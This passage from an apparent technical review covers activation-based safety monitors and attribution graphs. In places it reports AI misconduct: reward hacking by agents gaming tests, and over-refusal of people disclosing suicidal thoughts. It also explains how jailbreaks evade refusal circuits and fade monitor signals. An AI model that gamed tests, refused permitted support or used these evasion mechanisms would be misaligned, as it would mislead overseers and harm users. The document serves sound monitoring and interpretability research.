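| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

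Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations no longer fit in the training chips' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts.

The selected probe had difficulty with conversations of several turns as well as with length. Although its training data included such conversations, it missed 26% of the attacks in them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. No classifier was best on all nine test sets.

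The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, and the two that the researchers chose for comparison both used maxima much like MultiMax. The better one had a weighted error of 2.5%, which is not clearly different from the selected probe's 2.6%. Some of the apparent progress during the search came from lucky random starting values. The researchers trained each of their probes from 100 different starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, but choosing a better design helped far more than these repeated runs.

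### A second opinion for uncertain prompts

Google DeepMind's cascade can flag a prompt on its probe score alone, whereas Anthropic's always runs the text classifier before flagging a prompt. In DeepMind's cascade, prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold are flagged, and a language model decides the cases in between.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, so nearly all the expense comes from the middle group of prompts. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash still did better than Flash. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, which fits Anthropic's finding that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes.

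Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. This result is highly uncertain, though, because most of the error bars overlap and the cost curves were drawn using test data.

These experiments informed the probes that Google has since put into user-facing versions of Gemini. The main text of Kramár and colleagues' paper doesn't identify the deployed architecture, explain what happens to a flagged prompt, or report a flag rate on live traffic. Google's published evidence is therefore more useful for designing probes than for estimating how often they affect Gemini's users.

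### Rakuten's SAE probes

Rakuten needed to remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Missing a phone number was worse than flagging a harmless number, so the company wanted very high recall, meaning that the monitor should find nearly all the personal data. Rakuten also could not train on real customers' messages because of privacy. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies trained their classifiers entirely on synthetic text, then tested them on real messages in English and Japanese.

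The monitor runs a smaller "sidecar" model, Llama 3.1 8B, over each message instead of reading the activations of the model that answers the user. It passes the sidecar's layer 12 activations to an SAE with 32,768 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then labels every token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

Goodfire tested probes on three datasets: one that matched the synthetic training data, one that mixed in synthetic examples closer to real messages, and one of real production messages. The SAE probes had higher recall than probes on raw activations, and their performance dropped considerably less between synthetic and real text. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probes, but they also did worse on real messages, despite an extensive search for good settings.

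This is one of the better results for SAE features, because the competing probes weren't limited to a single token at the end of the prompt. It is the opposite of what Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues found on shifted data. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including a larger shift from training data to real data and a smaller SAE, which may split its features less. The task also required labeling individual tokens, and much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. On English-only synthetic data, the SAE probes had no advantage.

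DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned on the task, matched the SAE probe when a prediction had to mark the exact beginning and end of each piece of personal data, and beat it when covering half of the tokens was enough. The case for SAE features is therefore weaker against a fine-tuned text classifier than against other probes.

In the published comparison with prompted models, the SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when asked to find personal data. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 performed about as well as the probe but cost roughly 10 and 500 times as much. The probe is cheaper mainly because it uses a small model that doesn't have to write an answer, so a raw-activation probe on the same model would save about as much.

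Rakuten still has to run Llama 3.1 8B on every message. Anthropic and Google avoid this extra computation by reading activations they already have. Because Rakuten's monitor runs on a separate model, it works with any answering model, including one reached through an API. Rakuten can also add another probe to the sidecar with very little extra computation, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need more training or a second copy.

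The monitor avoids the long-input problem by processing text in overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens. This works for phone numbers, which are usually recognisable from nearby words, but would work less well for a harmful request whose meaning depends on something much earlier in the conversation.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it develops a platform for interpreting and monitoring models and uses it with customers. It published the comparison in which DeBERTa performed better, but not the analysis behind its statement that the probe's features are easy to interpret. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes in 2025, in what Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs to guard an enterprise's language models.

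### Changes during 2026

Anthropic's newer models have wider safeguards, but a flagged query isn't always refused. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers some flagged queries to Fable 5 instead. The novelist from the opening example might then get help from the weaker model, which is less frustrating than getting none.

These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable safeguards cover cybersecurity as well as biology. But they do interrupt some legitimate work, and Anthropic said it tuned them conservatively to release the model sooner.

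By September, Anthropic had reduced false alarms below their level at Fable 5's launch, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 could also look for vulnerabilities in source code, although its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. A developer may therefore accept more false alarms as its models become more capable, even while its classifiers improve. These figures describe whole sets of safeguards, so they don't show how well any individual probe worked.

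Activation monitors could also be used during training. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a good score without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key to a coding test. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests of AI agents. Its examples include copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests, so the figure covers more than outright sabotage.

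To detect reward hacking, Goodfire used raw activations instead of SAE features. It calculated a single direction from simple synthetic code examples, the difference between the average activations with and without reward hacking. Goodfire reports that its probes generalised well beyond their training data and caught cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning. If such a probe detected reward hacking during training, a developer could pause the run and fix the test that rewards cheating.

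*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* addresses the same problem with sparse autoencoders. It trains them on the residual stream and uses linear classifiers to estimate reward hacking at each token. This is a research method and has not been deployed.

To interpret its signal, Goodfire looked for the internet passages that activated it most strongly. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that cheated by hiding information in images. Both support the label "cheating", but neither is an act of cheating. The signal therefore still needs testing on hard negatives, such as an agent's honest report that a coding test has a loophole.

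## How an attribution graph traces an output to its causes

Suppose a user asks whether it's safe to mix bleach with vinegar, and the model starts its answer with "No". An SAE might show a hundred active features at that point, including ones for bleach, cleaning and questions, but it doesn't show which of them led to "No". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that many active features have no effect on the output, and that features at many layers often produce it together.

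An attribution graph estimates what caused a model to produce one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the version described here in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), using a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Features that imitate the MLPs

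An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, so its features describe what the model represents but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using only a few active features. These features can then replace the MLP's neurons.

A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

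a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ_(k≤ℓ) W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k)

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature values, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. A feature at layer 3 of a 20-layer model therefore has 18 decoder directions, one for each layer it writes to. Training uses the same kind of loss as an SAE, with the prediction error summed over all layers.

The extra decoders make graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over several layers, and per-layer transcoders represent each repetition with a separate feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced it with features at layer 1. But if the repeated steps matter in the original model, the shorter graph hides them.

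### A substitute model, corrected for one prompt

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model. Its attention layers are unchanged, but each layer receives slightly wrong results from the layers before it, so errors build up. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

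Match rates vary widely between tests. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original 98.7% of the time on a narrow set of task prompts. A match rate therefore applies only to the model, transcoder and prompts tested.

A substitute that is right half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt, with two corrections:

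- They add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to predict. Each such part becomes an error node.
- They record the original model's attention patterns and normalisation divisors on the prompt, and hold them constant.

The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. Because it is built to do so, the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

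Freezing those quantities (holding them constant) makes the effect of one feature on another linear. For example, a transformer normalises a vector before each attention or MLP step, roughly by dividing it by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a feature adds 1 to the first number, the vector is (4, 4), its length is about 5.66, and the result is (0.71, 0.71). The second number has changed too, even though the feature added nothing to it. With the divisor frozen at 5, the result is (0.8, 0.8), and adding twice as much has exactly twice the effect.

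Freezing the attention pattern works similarly. If the last token puts 30% of its attention on "bleach", that share stays at 30% even if the features change. The only nonlinear step left in the local model is each feature's threshold.

### What an edge measures

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of the linear connection between the two. The connection strength comes from the source's decoder directions, the target's encoder direction, and whatever the frozen attention layers do to the signal on the way:

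w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the direction the target reads, and J(ℓ) is the linear map for all the frozen routes from the source at that layer to the target. The sum covers every layer at which the source writes before the target reads.

If both features are on the same token and attention isn't involved, J drops out and the connection strength is a sum of dot products. Suppose the source writes (0.5, 0) at layer 3 and (0.3, 0.2) at layer 4, and the target at layer 5 reads the direction (1, 0.5). The dot products are 0.5 and 0.4, so the connection strength is 0.9. If the source's activation is 2, the edge weight is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

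The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. Likewise, the weights of the edges into an output token's node add up to its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The graph also has a node for each token of the prompt. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the transcoder explains where the errors come from.

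### A graph small enough to add up

In an invented graph for the answer "No", two input features respond to "bleach" and "mixing", with activations of 2 and 1. An intermediate feature responds to toxic fumes, and there is one error node. The fumes feature has three incoming edges:

- from "bleach": 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- from "mixing": 1 × 0.6 = 0.6
- from the error node: 0.6

These add up to 3.0. If that is above the feature's threshold, its activation is 3. Its connection to "No" has a strength of 0.5, so that edge has a weight of 1.5. "Mixing" also has a direct edge of 0.3 to "No", and the error node has one of 0.2, which brings the logit to 2.0. Multiplying along each route gives its share:

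| Path | Calculation | Contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| bleach → fumes → "No" | 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.9 | 45% |
| mixing → fumes → "No" | 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% |
| mixing → "No" | 1 × 0.3 | 0.3 | 15% |
| error → fumes → "No" | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 | 15% |
| error → "No" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |

"Bleach" accounts for 45% of the logit, "mixing" for 30% and the error node for 25%. A quarter of the logit is therefore unexplained, even though the error node contributes only 10% directly.

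Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a real graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node, which is 75% here. The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's inputs that features supply, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Features supply 90% of the inputs to "No" (influence 1) and 80% of those to the fumes feature (influence 0.75), so the completeness score is about 86%.

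On one real prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 when they used per-layer transcoders. The choice of transcoder greatly changed the replacement score, which measures whole paths, but barely changed completeness, which measures single steps. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which presents an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement and completeness scores of about 0.8 and 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which are much smaller than Haiku.

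Real graphs also contain negative edges, which make percentages hard to interpret. If one feature adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 2, their shares of the total are 300% and −200%. Anthropic's influence calculation therefore ignores the signs and scales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, which changes the shares to 60% and 40%. Influence then measures how much a feature matters, but not whether it pushed towards the output or against it.

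### From thousands of nodes to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues put the scaled edge weights in a matrix A and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers paths of one step, A² covers paths of two steps, and so on. The entries of B for the output give each node's total influence on the output. The software ranks the nodes by this influence, keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it, and then prunes the edges in a similar way. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. In one example, switching from a loose pruning setting to the default cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

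*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler rule, dropping every edge below a fixed size. Selecting edges by influence is better for explaining an output, because a large edge can lead to a feature that barely affects that output.

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model completes an acronym for a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", and three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the researchers merged the three into a "supernode". They grouped features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

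Reading one graph this way can take an experienced person about two hours, according to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). The paper's alternative measures how each feature responds to a few related prompts and groups features that respond to the same concept. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups and had a replacement score of 0.53. A published graph that people had annotated used 21 features in five groups and had a score of 0.30.

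To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Austin" to questions about the other 49 states by suppressing one state's features and boosting those for Texas. This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups for Texas, 38 with the human-made ones and none with random features. Boosting the most influential features regardless of meaning worked for only six. The method was less reliable on other topics, even though the researchers searched for the best settings for each swap. Success rates ranged from 78% for swapping book authors to 19% for painters' first names.

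Language models can also do the labelling. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline that produces useful annotations, but its grouping step doesn't use the features' layers, their positions, or the edges between them.

### Checking the graph against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers usually test it by changing a group of features in the original model and seeing whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

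In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with the Dallas prompt on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital mostly unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues got the same result on Gemma 2 2B, where the top answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%).

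These changes were large. Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. Anthropic's researchers also often had to set features to negative values to change the output, and they suspect their interventions capture only part of the mechanism.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. With attention frozen, changing a feature has almost exactly the direct effect that the edge predicts, because both come from the same linear calculation. The test is informative because it shows whether the change carries through several features to the output. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

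To test graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on another feature, as estimated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. They also compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same disturbances. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably in later layers.

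Thresholds are one reason a feature's share can differ from the effect of removing it. In the bleach example, removing the "bleach" feature lowers the fumes feature's input from 3.0 to 1.2. If the fumes feature's threshold is 1, the logit falls by 0.9, matching the 45% share. If the threshold is 1.5, the fumes feature switches off and the logit falls by 1.5, or 75%.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that matching outputs can't prove that a transcoder's features correspond to anything in the original model, because two mechanisms can give the same outputs in every test and still work differently inside. Interventions partly address this objection because they change the original model itself, but they usually test whole groups of features at once and check only the direction of the effect.

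*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) raises a further doubt about the features themselves, reporting that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, the transcoder has often just picked out neurons the model already had. The paper also argues for judging a replacement model by how well it works as a whole, because it can predict each MLP's output well and still work poorly overall.

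### What graphs fail to explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those cover only a small part of what the model does.

Frozen attention is a common cause of failure. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended where it did. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" back to the position after option (B). It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information had affected where the model attended.

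Newer methods add attention to the graph. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to the graph. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention nodes for Qwen3-1.7B, using a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. Many tools, including Draye and colleagues' tool, still freeze attention.

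Anthropic's largest transcoder for Haiku, with 30 million features, left a normalised error of about 22%. Error nodes cause the most trouble on unusual text. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that a familiar name normally suppresses. If that suppression leads to a made-up answer, the suppressed feature is part of the cause, but it has no node in the graph unless researchers already suspect it and add one.

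Each graph covers a single prompt. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare graphs to "execution traces" in a joint review by researchers from five organisations. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### The cost of one graph

The transcoder has to be trained only once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for the 9B version. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, and needed about 4 terabytes to store the compressed activations.

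Each graph then takes its own computation, most of it to calculate edges. For every target node, the software runs a backward pass from the target through the model to find the strength of every incoming connection. By default, the *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, a version of the tool from Hanna and colleagues, traces back from at most 7,500 features. With their largest transcoders, the 18-layer model and Haiku averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, so 100 tokens would be enough to reach that limit.

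A backward pass of this kind takes at most about as much arithmetic as a forward pass over the same text. It can take less because it skips the layers after the target and the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer layer. If it uses a third of the weights in each layer and half of the layers on average, it takes about a sixth as much arithmetic as a forward pass. By this rough estimate, computing a graph with 7,500 targets takes as much arithmetic as 1,250 to 7,500 forward passes over the whole text.

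The gap is wider when a model is writing an answer, because the key-value cache lets it process only the newest token at each step. With 100 tokens of text, explaining one output token would take roughly 125,000 to 750,000 times as much arithmetic as writing it. Without a limit on the number of targets, doubling the length of the text would roughly quadruple the arithmetic needed for the graph, since there would be twice as many backward passes and each would cover twice as much text.

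The wait is less extreme because the software runs up to 256 backward passes at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which also stops at 7,500 features, reports that each graph takes from seconds for Qwen3 0.6B to a minute or two for the 14B model. At that rate, tracing every token of a 300-token answer from the 14B model would take five to ten hours. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to check computer code, skips prompts longer than 550 characters to keep the text manageable.

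## What tracing shows about harmful requests and refusals

Attribution graphs are too slow to check answers live, but a developer could study a few in advance to learn which tokens and features a faster monitor should read. The graphs would need to show when a model detects a harmful request and what happens to that signal afterwards, because detection doesn't always lead to a refusal.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches a refusal

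When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, it refused, because the two produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone, so the refusal depends on combining the two words. Its refusals usually start with "I", so the researchers could trace back from that token.

They also made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public test of refusals. Several dozen features consistently had a strong influence when Haiku refused. Together with estimates of how features interact across prompts in general, the graphs suggest this sequence:

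1. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, become active. These features mostly respond to ordinary documents.
2. They activate general "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harmful or inappropriate request, typically in a chat.
3. The general features activate refusal features in later layers.

The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate dangers during pretraining, and that later training connects them to the general features. They found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, which supports this explanation.

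The general features look like better candidates for a monitor than features for particular dangers, which would also respond to a textbook about those dangers. But these graphs trace the influential features on prompts that Haiku refused, so they don't show whether the same features are active when a jailbreak succeeds.

### A request that Haiku recognised too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak in which the user hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make the weapon. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the name and gave a sentence of basic information. It then declined to go into detail.

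Haiku refuses the same request at once when a user asks it directly. Features for the weapon combine with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those features activate the harmful-request features, and Haiku refuses.

The graph for the puzzle showed no sign that Haiku had put the name together before writing it. Several groups of features each made particular letters more likely, and their effects combined into the right word only at the output. Haiku had about a 10% chance of misspelling the name.

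Haiku could start answering the disguised request without understanding it, so a monitor that read only the prompt would have had little to detect. This is a counterexample to one of the hopes for activation monitors, that a model must understand a disguised request before it can answer. The table shows how active the relevant features were at three points, compared with their activity on the direct request.

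| Position | Features | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | two that seem related to harmful requests or refusals | about 2% |
| The weapon's name, when Haiku first wrote it | two that may be related to harmful requests or refusals | about 30% and 10% |
| The name again, as Haiku restated the request | two for making the weapon | about 80% |

The rows describe different features, so they don't show a single signal growing. Another refusal-related feature reached 30% at the end of the prompt, but it was less specific.

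Even after writing the name, Haiku did not immediately refuse. The researchers suspected that it had represented the weapon and the request for instructions but had not connected them. To test this, they activated a feature for making the weapon when Haiku first wrote the name, at ten times the feature's later strength. The harmful-request features became active, and Haiku could refuse at once. Activating features for the weapon in general raised the chance of a refusal to at most 6%.

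Even after recognizing the harmful request, Haiku didn't stop answering right away. Just after restating the request, it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. Once it had started listing ingredients, it was very likely to continue to the end of the sentence or clause. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence then combined with harmful-request features to produce "However".

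A streaming monitor that read the harmful-request features while Haiku restated the request might use this gap to stop the answer a sentence before Haiku stopped itself. A monitor that looked for signs of an upcoming refusal would probably react later.

However, this is one partly successful jailbreak on a model from 2024, and changing one word of the puzzle could make Haiku likely to refuse earlier. The explanation is also incomplete, because part of the mechanism runs through attention, which the graph leaves out. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features, Haiku mostly refused directly if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if they let attention respond to the change. This was also one of the cases where the graph was readable, and jailbreaks that work in other ways may leave different signs.

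### Recognising harm without refusing

Haiku began to comply before it had recognised the request. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a different failure in four other models. Their activations contained strong harm signals at the end of the prompt, but the models then complied with 95–100% of harmful requests under the paper's strongest attack.

Models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in their activations. When Zhao and colleagues pushed activations along the harmfulness direction, models could interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's internal representation of harm. They also found cases in which a model internally represented an instruction as harmless but refused it anyway.

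The best layer and token for a monitor may depend on this difference. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It found similar patterns in Qwen2.5 7B and replicated the structure across five model families. Earlier work it cites measured harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal a few tokens later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. A probe on the last token of the prompt may therefore be detecting an upcoming refusal.

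However, *HARC* also reports jailbreaks that suppress the harm signal before the answer begins. A developer can check whether a probe has learned to detect harm or refusal by testing it separately on harmful requests that the model refused and on those it answered.

### Refusing people in distress

Someone who writes to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts usually wants support, so a refusal can do harm. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar et al., 2026) tested eight models on about 3,200 social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21–28% of posts and Llama 3.1 8B with 9–19%. The other six models failed to engage much less often.

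To find out why, the researchers used a method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which found such a direction in 13 open chat models. They averaged the activations for 255 harmful instructions and for 255 harmless ones, none of which mentioned suicide or self-harm. The difference between the averages gives the refusal direction. If d is that direction scaled to length 1, this formula removes it from an activation:

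h′ = h − (h·d)d

For example, if d is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), the result is (0, 4).

The next table shows what happened when Goel and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token. The last three rows use Reddit posts. The model had originally failed to engage with about half of these posts.

| Measure | Phi-4-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 95% → 12% | 87% → 2% |
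| Posts explicitly refused | 19.7% → 0.5% | 18.6% → 0% |
| Responses that named the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% → 38.4% | 73.7% → 52.6% |
| Responses with at least one safety problem | 44.7% → 71.4% | 48.2% → 71.9% |

Removing a random direction had little effect on refusals of harmful requests, so the refusal direction seems to contribute to refusing both dangerous requests and people in distress. After the refusal direction was removed, the models engaged more often but mentioned the risk less, and a language-model judge found more problems in their responses.

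Response guidelines written with clinicians worked much better, significantly reducing the share of problematic responses in 22 of 24 comparisons. When the researchers added the refusal component back to Phi-4-mini with the guidelines in place, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of responses had a safety problem. A monitor that measures only the tendency to refuse would miss most of what makes these responses good or bad.

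The refusal direction separated harmful from harmless held-out instructions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in six models, so it would do very well in an ordinary test of a harm monitor. But posts that Phi-4-mini and Llama explicitly refused also tended to score higher on it than posts they engaged with (AUROC 0.73 to 0.93). A monitor that used this direction to block conversations might therefore cut off some of the people who most need a reply.

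The study doesn't show how often this would happen, because those AUROCs compare the posts only with one another. Measuring false alarms would require setting a threshold on harmful requests and then applying it to the posts. The other four models also refused too rarely for most of the tests. In one test the researchers could run, on 20 refusals by gpt-oss-20b, the direction did no better than guessing.

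### Merging the graphs for one response

Goel and colleagues also used attribution graphs to look at how models write such responses. They chose up to ten distinctive words from each response, made a graph for each word, and merged the graphs. If a response has K graphs, the importance of a feature is

importance = 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)/K

Here r is the feature's rank in each graph, from near 0 for the most influential to 1 for the least. A feature absent from a graph gets a rank of 1.

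This formula favours features that are influential throughout a response. With ten graphs, a feature ranked 0.6 in all of them has an importance of 0.4, while a feature ranked 0.1 in one graph and absent from the rest has an importance of only 0.09. A feature that represents danger but is influential at only a single word could therefore rank near the bottom of the merged graph.

The researchers merged graphs for 20 responses from three small models:

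- **Gemma 2 2B (six responses):** features for distress and danger were active, but so were features for hedging and disclaimers, which appeared in five responses.
- **Llama 3.2 1B (seven):** the most prominent features related to the style of online forums, first-person disclosure and apology. Features for depression and safety had only weak or indirect links to the output.
- **Qwen2.5 1.5B (seven):** features for suicide risk led to features for crisis resources, but the supportive wording came mostly from a separate group.

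These patterns suggest that a model can represent a risk without that representation affecting its response. If so, a monitor could detect the risk from activations even when the answer is generic. But the method may partly account for these patterns, because stylistic features are the most likely to recur throughout a response.

The sample also can't show what makes a response go wrong, because the researchers selected all 20 responses for high scores on "inattention", which means overlooking signs of distress or danger, and had no attentive responses for comparison. They had to trace Qwen2.5's responses through a different model, Qwen3 1.7B, because no transcoders were available for Qwen2.5. Qwen3's most likely next token matched the word under study in only 38 of 70 graphs. Goel and colleagues call all these graphs descriptive and propose comparing refused posts with similar ones that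 the model engaged with.

### Signals that fade during an answer

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) traces jailbreaks through whole answers. It studies seven kinds of attack on five models from the Llama and Vicuna families. Its circuits consist of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and MLP layers instead of sparse features.

Researchers first trained probes on 200 pairs of harmful prompts and harmless rewrites to tell the two apart. They then looked for the components that most strongly favoured words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one attention head stood out for refusals and another for affirmative answers.

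Five of the seven attacks raised the affirmation head to at least 98% of the strength it usually has on harmless prompts. Five lowered the refusal head to between 10% and 76% of the strength it usually has on harmful prompts. The other two left the refusal head almost unchanged, so a monitor reading it might catch those attacks even when the model complied.

Across all the attacks, prompts that shifted the two heads more also scored as safer on the probe. The correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the model. Some correlation is expected because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words, and the words to choose the heads. If the reported p-values come from the standard test, they correspond to only about 15 to 30 prompts per model. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, and the important heads were in the same places in both, so the results from the five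 models aren't all independent.

The token-by-token results are more useful for a streaming monitor. In one attack, Llama 2 7B answered directly, and the refusal head's activity stayed fairly low throughout. In another, the model began with an apology. The refusal head was strongly active at first and the probe classified the opening tokens as harmful, but both signals then faded and the model gave the attacker a useful answer.

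A monitor that used only the latest tokens could miss the second attack after the opening, so it should retain any early alarm. The score may have fallen because the apology ended, rather than because the model's recognition of harm faded, because two of the three types of probe had directions that separated words like "Sure" and "certain" from words like "Sorry" and "cannot".

To settle this, researchers would need to measure harmfulness and refusal separately on the answer's tokens, as *HARC* begins to do. He et al. illustrate each attack with one selected prompt and study only single-turn attacks. They propose a detector that combines the probe with the heads but haven't tested it.

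### A graph of fourteen turns

An attacker can also wear a model down over a long conversation. To keep the graphs of such conversations small, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reduce each turn to one average activation:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_n)/n

An ordinary SAE trained on these averages represents each turn with up to 128 features. A 10-turn, 250-token conversation then needs about 5,000 nodes across four layers instead of 128,000.

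Averaging favours properties that persist across a turn. In a 100-token turn, a hostile tone that adds 0.3 to every token's activation adds 0.3 to the average, while a single word that adds 5 to one token's activation adds only 0.05. The SAE therefore tends to learn features for the topic, style or purpose of a turn.

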